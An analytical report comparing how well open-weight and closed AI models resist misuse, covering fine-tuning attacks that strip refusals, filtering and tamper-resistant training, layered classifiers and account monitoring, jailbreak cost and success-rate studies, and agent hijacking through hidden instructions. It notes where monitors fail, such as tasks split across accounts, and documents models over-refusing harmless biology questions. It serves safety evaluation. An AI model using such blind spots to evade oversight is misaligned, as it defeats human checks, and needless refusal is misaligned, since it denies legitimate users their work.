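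Z.ai argued for open release at the launch, before Anthropic's analysis came out. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not only a few makers of closed models. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. The dispute is over whether defenders gain more than attackers do.

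In an interview with Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica argued that limits on American developers would not stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. This is a strong objection to restrictions in one country, but a weaker one to safeguards that every developer could adopt, if such safeguards existed.

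By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought this weakened the case for banning them (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But attackers who run their own copy leave no records with a provider, so even a successful attack might never be traced to the model.

By the end of the month, Lambert (2026) was reconsidering in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", seemed to mark when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. These disclosures are ambiguous evidence about GLM-5.3, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a disclosure doesn't show which model found the flaw or whether an attacker had already exploited it.

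### Twenty-one models, none of them resistant

GLM-5.3 is one of many open-weight models whose safeguards can be removed. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI built TamperBench, which runs a standard set of tampering attacks. The team used it on 21 leading open-weight models and got past the safety protections of all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

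Such a uniform result makes it unlikely that a few careless developers are to blame. It doesn't show that all the models were equally easy to alter, and the effort required is important if a defence is meant to make attacks harder. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, added that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its refusals after hosted fine-tuning, which supports this.

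### Filtering the training data

If refusals are fragile because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it. Before the main phase of training, software scans the training documents and removes those that teach, for example, how to work with dangerous pathogens. An attacker who later removes the refusals then has a model that knows little about the subject and has to teach it.

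The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences applied after training had withstood. They were no worse at unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

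It is hard to avoid removing harmless documents because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 10,000 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It removes 9,500 dangerous documents and 199,800 harmless ones, and misses 500 dangerous ones. A stricter filter would catch more of those 500 but also remove more useful science. Casper and colleagues add that larger models may learn more from each document the filter misses. Mistakes are also expensive because a developer may discover them only after a long training run.

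The gpt-oss study was less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology documents and cut several other biology data sets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected this to leave gpt-oss weaker in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well as expected from its general ability. But halving a data set still leaves a model a lot to learn from, so the result counts more against partial reduction than against thorough removal.

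Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless documents, and researchers can't yet predict when this will happen.

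Filtering also can't stop someone from giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt. An attacker with the right documents, or a web search tool that can find them, can therefore get around part of the defence without training the model.

Computer security is a harder case for filtering than biology, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to be good at finding vulnerabilities, so filtering out that knowledge would have defeated the purpose of the model.

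### Training weights to resist tampering

A developer can instead try to make the finished weights hard to retrain. In ordinary safety training, the developer checks how the model behaves now. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise:

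L(θ) + λ × average of H(A(θ)) over many attacks A

L(θ) measures how badly the model does ordinary tasks. A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and H measures how much harmful ability those altered weights have. λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for more resistance. If λ is zero, the developer ignores attacks. A very high λ may prevent misuse by making the model bad at everything.

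Tamirisa and colleagues used this approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The approach is weak because a developer can simulate only some of the possible attacks, and an attacker can choose a method or setting the developer didn't include. Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined defences of this kind and found that small changes to the test could break safeguards that had looked durable.

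Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. That would still be useful against an attacker with little money or skill. Saad Hossain, who led the Waterloo study, said that current defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model will stay safe once others can modify it.

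Because people share altered models, a defence has to hold against the most capable person willing to publish one. Suppose a new method raised the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals a hundredfold, from Anthropic's estimate of $1,200 to $120,000. Most individuals could not pay that, but a company or a government could, and if it published the altered model, everyone else could download it for free.

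## Safeguards that a provider adds around a model

A provider that keeps its weights private can add system-level safeguards around the model instead of relying on trained refusals alone. OpenAI and Anthropic use several layers of these safeguards around their strongest models, mainly to prevent misuse in biology, chemistry and computer security.

### One request through a hosted system

A graduate student who asks a hosted model why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing probably means no harm, but the answer could also help someone who wants to misuse the virus.

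Many systems start with an input filter, a small model that classifies the request before the main model answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, its filters sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them instead. Users were told about the switch.

Filters can react too strongly to the wording of a request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of closed models and agent software on 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard, for example in an attached protein file. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the published research and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every combination refused the published research more often. The two rates were closely correlated (0.91), which suggests that the safeguards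 were reacting more to words like "pathogen" than to the underlying biology. Some of the published research could also be misused, so some refusals of it may have been correct.

If the request passes the input filter, the main model reads it and may refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this layer alone. GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of prompts in the most severe biology category, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless prompts, up from 1.1%. The model's own refusals can account for only a small part of the blocking a user experiences. In Wintermute and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 refused 4% of the published research tasks, while OpenAI's filters blocked 40% before the model could respond.

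Another set of filters checks the answer. While GPT-6 Astra writes, classifiers look for patterns in its internal signals that may come before harmful content. If they find one, the system pauses the answer until another check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also runs a fast classifier on every conversation to find those about biology, chemistry or computer security. A reasoning model then compares the answers in those conversations with a list of threats. These checks can catch a harmful answer to an innocently worded question, but they may miss a project split into harmless-looking steps across several conversations.

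Account monitoring can connect those steps. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI may send accounts that reach a risk threshold to automated or human review. It can then make refusals stricter, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool and accepts that its automated systems may flag some useful defensive work. Monitoring is also less effective against someone who divides the work among several accounts or companies, and suspending an account can't take back answers the user already has.

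### The cost to legitimate users

Filters now take much less computing to run. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model alone and 4.4% of the time with filters around it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), that early system added 23% to the computing required and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Its successor screens every exchange with a probe of the model's activations, which takes little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%, and the refusal rate is 0.05%.

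Filters that rarely trigger overall can still heavily affect one group of users. Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a switch, so the student with the failing experiment would probably have seen no improvement.

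Providers can relax the safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a software flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% under a programme for verified defenders.

Layers work best when they make different mistakes. Suppose a harmful request gets past the model's refusals with probability m and past the filters with probability f. If the two failures are independent:

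chance of getting through both = m × f

If a harmful request has a 5% chance of getting past the model's refusals and a 10% chance of getting past the provider's classifiers, it has a 0.5% chance of getting past both, provided the two layers fail independently. If the same wording defeats both layers, the chance could be as high as 5%. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

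Wrong refusals by the model and the filters roughly add together. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and the filters independently block 3%, then 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%, of harmless requests are refused or blocked. A good filter can also hide a weak model. In the formula for harmful requests, if f is close to zero, almost nothing gets through, even if the model itself refuses almost nothing.

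### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its filters

The non-profit SecureBio found a case of this kind before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is unusually informative because OpenAI gave the testers several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on.

One benchmark tested whether an AI agent could evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies use to avoid making dangerous sequences. The table shows how often each version refused.

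| Version | Model's own biology safeguards | Outer biology filters | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Railfree" research version | Off | Off | 0% |
| Early version | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | On | Off | 100% |
| Three production configurations | On | On | 100% |

For this task, the early version's resistance came almost entirely from the filters. OpenAI's previous pre-release models had refused every request even without the filters, so the weakness was new. SecureBio reported it on 30 October, four days after getting access, and received updated versions on 6 November. A customer testing the production service could not have found the problem, because the filters blocked every request both before and after the fix.

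Some of the early version's answers were less dangerous than others because it replaced a high-risk sequence with a harmless one before helping with the evasion. SecureBio points out that a user might be able to apply the same help to a harmful sequence. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the benchmark, so the safeguards were blocking an ability the model had.

The model's own refusals matter even when the filters block everything in a test. An attacker may find a jailbreak that gets past the filters, or OpenAI may switch them off for a trusted customer whose account someone later steals. In either case, the early version would have done little to stop the attacker.

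If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, people could have run a model that refused about one in fifty requests on this task. The updated version would have refused every request at first, but people could have removed its refusals, as they did with GLM-5.3's. A provider protects a closed model's refusals by keeping the weights private, and adds filters that users can't switch off.

This is a single benchmark of direct requests, so a score of 100% doesn't show that the updated version can withstand jailbreaks. The result also doesn't mean that closed models generally depend on their filters, since OpenAI's earlier models passed the same test without filters.

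### BioTIER and the range of refusals

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, compared refusals across a much wider range of models. Experts wrote SecureBio's 542 test prompts and sorted them into three risk tiers:

- **Catastrophe avoidance** (249 prompts) covers the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse to discuss with any ordinary user.
- **Biomedical dual-use research** (149 prompts) covers risky topics that models should discuss only with verified researchers.
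- **Related biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including some close to dangerous subjects, which models should always answer.

The researchers gave each prompt to each model ten times. They counted a block by the provider as a refusal, so a closed model's score reflects its whole hosted system. They used three other AI models to judge the remaining answers.

Across 52 models, refusal rates for the 398 high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for gpt-oss-120b. Some closed models refused fewer prompts than that, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at 41.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 models at roughly 9% to 12%. A single high-risk theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four strictest Claude models wrongly answered, and most of the other models shared this weakness.

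The strictest models also refused more harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Many of the questions wrongly refused bordered on dangerous topics. But stronger refusal didn't always have this effect. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by 28 points, with almost no change in how often it answered harmless ones.

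That increase came from new blocks at the provider's API. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found more such changes in the autumn. The table gives the first and last scores for each model.

| Model | Period in 2026 | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Within about 2 points |
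| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Within about 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight rise, to about 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |

In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 refused most of the harmless questions, which suggests that SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* understates over-refusal by calling it a minority problem. A week later, the model answered many more of these questions while still refusing nearly all the high-risk prompts. Much of its earlier caution therefore wasn't needed to block direct requests.

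Scores can change from one day to the next, so a result applies to a hosted system only at the time of testing. BioTIER measures only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful to an attacker. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English.

### What a download leaves out

A simplified hosted system passes a request x through an input filter I, a model M and an output filter O:

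hosted answer = O(M(I(x)))

The downloaded weights contain only M. Someone who runs them can compute M(x) without using either filter. Any published filters are separate programs that this person can leave out, and the developer has no account to monitor or suspend.

Safeguards have done little to hinder tests of open-weight models. AISI found that they barely interfered with its cyber evaluations. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. But GLM-5.2 does have some trained refusals, since it refused 33.4% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts.

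People can also take a refused question to a more permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone did not consistently refuse 379 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk prompts, and using six models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio argues that even the strongest closed safeguards provide little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are available. This is a serious problem, but the size of the risk depends on how good the permissive model's answers are. A closed provider's safeguards can still keep attackers from using abilities that only its newest models have.

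### Separate filters for open models

Several developers have published filters that anyone can place around a model. OpenAI released two in October 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as open-weight models that reason from a written policy. OpenAI uses a similar reasoning model to check answers on its own service, so operators of open-weight models can build at least part of the same kind of system.

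Mistral followed in August 2026 with Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and Shieldstral applies it to a request, an answer or an image. *Shieldstral* (2026) defines the safety score from the raw scores z for the words "yes" and "no":

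s = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 2, then s is about 0.27. The standard cutoff is 0.5, so the content passes. An operator who lowers the cutoff to 0.2 would block it, but would also block more content that is harmless. In Mistral's own tests, Shieldstral had an average F1 score of 84.9% on text benchmarks and matched or beat models nearly seven times its size. F1 penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

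It did much worse on specialised biology. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the biology software company LatchBio, tested six filters on 33 tasks with hidden hazards and 40 legitimate tasks from *BioSecBench-Refusal*. The table shows four of the filters.

| Filter | Hidden hazards caught | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
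| Shieldstral, strictest cutoff tested | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Shieldstral tended to give legitimate tasks higher danger scores than hidden hazards (averaging 0.072 and 0.005, respectively), so changing its cutoff couldn't solve the problem. Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, but often for irrelevant reasons. It labelled many of them as code abuse, apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files, and used its weapons category 34 times on legitimate research but three times on hazards.

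The test was small, and it was very hard for this kind of filter because the hazards lay in biological data that the filters had no tools to analyse. Most of the filters also came with general safety categories instead of a biology policy. LatchBio describes the experiment as a study of one layer, not of a complete safety system. Its results show that an operator shouldn't rely on one open filter alone to screen advanced biology. They don't show that open filters are worse than closed providers' systems, which also missed many hidden hazards and blocked legitimate work in the related test by Wintermute and colleagues.

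According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, operators have to run Shieldstral themselves because Mistral offers no API for it. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install such a filter, but a hospital or a hosting company could still use one to screen ordinary harmful content from its own users.

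## How well closed and open models resist manipulation by prompt

An attacker who relies on prompts doesn't need the weights, so researchers can try the same attacks on closed and open-weight models. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, but they measured resistance differently: by hours of work, dollars, successes per attempt, or the share of harmful requests a model carries out. Some found open-weight models much less resistant, while one found little difference overall.

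### Hours of expert work

Xander Davies's team at AISI has spent two years looking for universal jailbreaks in leading models, often in cooperation with the developers. The team measures a model's resistance by how long it takes to find one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes, using a public attack it already knew. The second took more than seven hours, but the team had still broken every model it had tried.

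The time also depended on the subject and the company. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with misusing biology, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different providers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes most of the progress to investment. Companies have added classifiers and extra training for a few high-risk subjects, and some have done much more of this than others.

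Hours of work are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. They depend on the team's skill and on which attacks it already knows. Once someone publishes an attack that took experts seven hours to find, anyone can copy it in seconds.

Greater capability seems to have helped much less than investment. In data from a contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models that did better on difficult science questions also resisted attacks slightly better, but their science scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097 in a linear fit). If the same is true of newer models, the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones can't explain a large gap in resistance.

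In its written summary of the talk, FAR.AI also says that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies did not give this figure in the talk, and it has no other apparent published source. The closest remark in the talk is that AISI had seen "much, much less progress" where attackers can change the weights, since they can then remove any guardrails. If the figure comes from tests where attackers could change the weights, it doesn't measure resistance to prompts. Nobody can usefully compare it with other results without knowing the models, the attacks and the unit of measurement.

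### The price of a reusable attack

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI attacked four closed models under identical conditions and estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as hacking. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components, and their software recombined these into a wide range of attacks, using several hundred thousand prompts in all. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the same software.

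Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every domain, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok for computer security alone cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok.

A simple model shows what such a price means. If testing one candidate attack costs c dollars and a share q of all candidates are universal, the expected cost of finding one is:

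cost = c / q

At $2 per candidate, for example, a cost of $58 would mean that about one candidate in 29 works. If no candidate works, q is unknown and the researchers can only give a minimum cost. The true cost for the two strongest models could be $15,000 or $15 million.

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, and deliberately left some attacks out of the test. An expert might therefore break any of the four for less, while someone without the software might have to spend more.

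The weights of all four models are private, yet two of the models were easy to break. Keeping weights private makes strong defences possible, but the provider still has to build them. FAR.AI says that each weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence, often in a competitor's product.

### Successes per attempt

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models for prizes, without knowing which model they are attacking. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 covered 24 models. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, at 11.4%. These two results don't show the average difference between closed and open-weight models.

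Rates per attempt can look reassuringly low, but an attacker rarely stops after one. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten attempts at 0.3%, this is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%. At 11.4%, it is 1 − 0.886¹⁰, or about 70%.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
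|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26.0% |
| 11.4% | 11.4% | 70.2% | Nearly 100% |

The attacker is 38 times as likely to break the weaker model as the stronger one with one attempt, but only about four times as likely with 100. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects a model best when something limits the number of attempts. A provider can suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests, but someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying indefinitely.

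Gray Swan also runs its own tests of how well safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The tests include single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds for three closed models from November.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
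| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model was four times as easy to break as OpenAI's best model on chemistry and about twice as easy on biology. Closed models from different companies also differed considerably in FAR.AI's test.

### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. In practice, a model may nearly always refuse one request and nearly always carry out another. Suppose a model complies with 15% of requests on average. If every request has a 15% chance of success on each attempt, about 56% of requests will succeed at least once in five attempts. If the model instead always complies with the same 15% of requests and never with the rest, the success rate stays at 15% however many times each request is repeated.

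A test by Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave a result between these extremes. Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests from real users' conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). The models worked as agents with tools, in an environment cut off from the internet. They complied in about 15% of runs. On average, they complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs.

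The least resistant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. At least one of five attempts succeeded for 68.3% of requests, compared with the roughly 95% expected at that rate if the attempts were independent.

CAISI found the same pattern in agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent reads. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, it tried to make an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The rate would have been close to 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success.

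Success also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 of the red-teamers (26%) ever succeeded. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill are probably part of the reason they failed.

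Skilled attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work than the formula predicts. CAISI and AISI developed new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using one set of tasks and tested them on another. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Testing only with existing attacks can therefore greatly overstate a model's resistance.

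An attacker can also reuse an attack that worked on another model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true.

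### Hosted services and bare weights

Most tests of closed models measure a whole service, including its filters, while many tests of open-weight models measure only the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. For this index, the company says it tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers.

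The index combines five tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when prompts use common adversarial techniques. A model could refuse every harmful request by refusing everything, so the index also counts answers to harmless requests on similar subjects, though it gives refusals more weight. This first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as political bias.

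Artificial Analysis chose this arrangement to simulate how a motivated attacker would use each model. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from the scores whether developers of open-weight models do a worse job of training them to refuse. Suppose a closed and an open-weight model each comply with 10% of harmful requests, and the closed model's filters block 90% of those harmful responses. The closed service then complies with 1% of harmful requests and the open-weight model with 10%, even though the two models are equally resistant.

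The index also doesn't directly help a hospital choose between a closed model and an open-weight one that a company hosts with filters. The hospital would need a test of the hosted service.

### American tests of Chinese open-weight models

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reports one of the largest gaps in resistance to manipulation. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

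CAISI was comparing models by country, not by whether they were open or closed. One of the four American models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The announcement doesn't specify which models the 8% figure covers. If gpt-oss was among them, the more resistant group included an open-weight model, which would be evidence against openness as the main cause of the gap.

GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, did better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose and selected the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It also withstood more rounds of CAISI's automated, tailored attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than the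 American closed ones.

Biology was a weaker area for GLM-5.2, which answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters on and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters, which may account for some of the gap.

GLM-5.2's refusals also depended on how openly malicious a request was, and an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for work the model will do when asked in neutral terms. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits. Similarly, Kimi K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations when AISI and CAISI tested the model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

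Other tests rank GLM-5.2 differently. On an index of resistance to common attacks, the security company F5 gave it 46.58 in July 2026, compared with 81.13 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, 73.80 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and 93.08 for the closed Claude Sonnet 5. F5 and CAISI used different attacks and compared GLM-5.2 with different models, so both results may be correct. But a buyer who saw only one would be misled about how GLM-5.2 compares with other open-weight models.

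### A report that found little difference

A Chinese monitoring report on the third quarter of 2025 found that open-weight and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety. It covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control over AI systems. Open-weight models scored notably lower on safety only in biology.

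Part of the disagreement comes from comparing averages. Suppose 2%, 20% and 38% of attacks succeed against three closed models, and 18%, 20% and 22% succeed against three open-weight models. Both groups average 20%, but attacks succeed nine times as often against the best open-weight model as against the best closed one. FAR.AI's results suggest that closed models do vary this much. In the monitoring report's test of 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of all models scored above 80, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. The report is therefore compatible with the best closed models being well ahead.

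Results also depend on the type of attack. A benchmark with a fixed list of methods doesn't adapt to each model as a determined attacker would, and developers can train against methods that are already public. Several open-weight models do well on such tests. The cloud company Ubicloud found that Kimi and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 1.4 points of Claude on standard safety benchmarks. Three of the four models it tested refused 96% to 99% of the requests in one widely used set, and none of the ready-made attacks from another set worked on them. Ubicloud warns that a buyer who relied only on these tests would conclude that the open-weight models were about as safe as the closed one.

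Direct requests are even easier for models to resist. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?* describes tests by the company Holistic AI in which Claude 4.5, GPT-4.5 and the open-weight MiniMax M2 each gave safe responses more than 99% of the time, while Kimi K2 did so 81% of the time. A test in which most models refuse nearly everything can't show which of them would resist a skilled attacker longest.

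The exception for biology fits this explanation. Closed providers have put more resources into safeguards for biology than for most other subjects, and Davies found that one model took five hours to break on biology instead of 10 minutes. A survey of many models and subjects will mostly measure areas with less protection, where closed and open-weight models are more alike. The monitoring report also predates the models that did best in FAR.AI's test, so it can't show how large the gap is now.

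### Openness and the developer's effort

Models with the same form of release differ in how well they resist manipulation, which suggests that openness is not the main reason for weak resistance. The table shows the range of results within four groups, each either all closed or all open-weight. It includes *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco test that used automated attacks on eight open-weight models.

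| Test | Models | Attacker | Measure | Most resistant | Least resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Four closed | Automated, low effort | Cost of a universal jailbreak | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | $58 (Grok 4.5) |
| Chang and colleagues | Eight open-weight | Automated, over several messages | Attack success rate | 25.9% (Gemma 3 1B) | 92.8% (Mistral Large 2) |
| Arena | 15 open-weight | Dangerous requests from real users | Runs in which the model complied | 3.6% (Inkling 2 Small) | 44.2% (MiniMax M3.1 Flash) |
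| F5 | Chinese open-weight | Common attacks | Resistance score | 81.1 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 46.6 (GLM-5.2) |

Openness does not explain these ranges, and the developer's effort is a more likely explanation than general capability. The R² for capability was low in AISI's data, and the contest with 13 models showed no uniform link between capability and resistance.

Chang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing their results with what developers had published about their models. Mistral had said that Large 2 had no moderation mechanisms, and Meta had left much of the safety work to the companies that build on Llama. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 87.0% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 39.7% against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

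This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The researchers inferred the developers' priorities from documents instead of measuring how much work each had done. The most resistant model, Gemma 3 1B, has only a billion parameters and may have had trouble following any long conversation, including an attacker's. Cisco also sells products that protect AI models. Even so, the attacker's method made a large difference. On average, attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time with a single message and 64.2% of the time over several. Microsoft's Phi-4 tied with gpt-oss-20b for the best result on single messages, at 6.4%, but 54.2% of the longer attacks on it succeeded.

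A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes closer to separating the effect of effort from that of openness. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the model through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added filters or blocked known attacks. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three simple attacks then succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One was a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

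DeepSeek controlled the service, so open weights did not cause that failure. A closed model with equally little protection would probably have failed the same way. But a fix on DeepSeek's service wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded.

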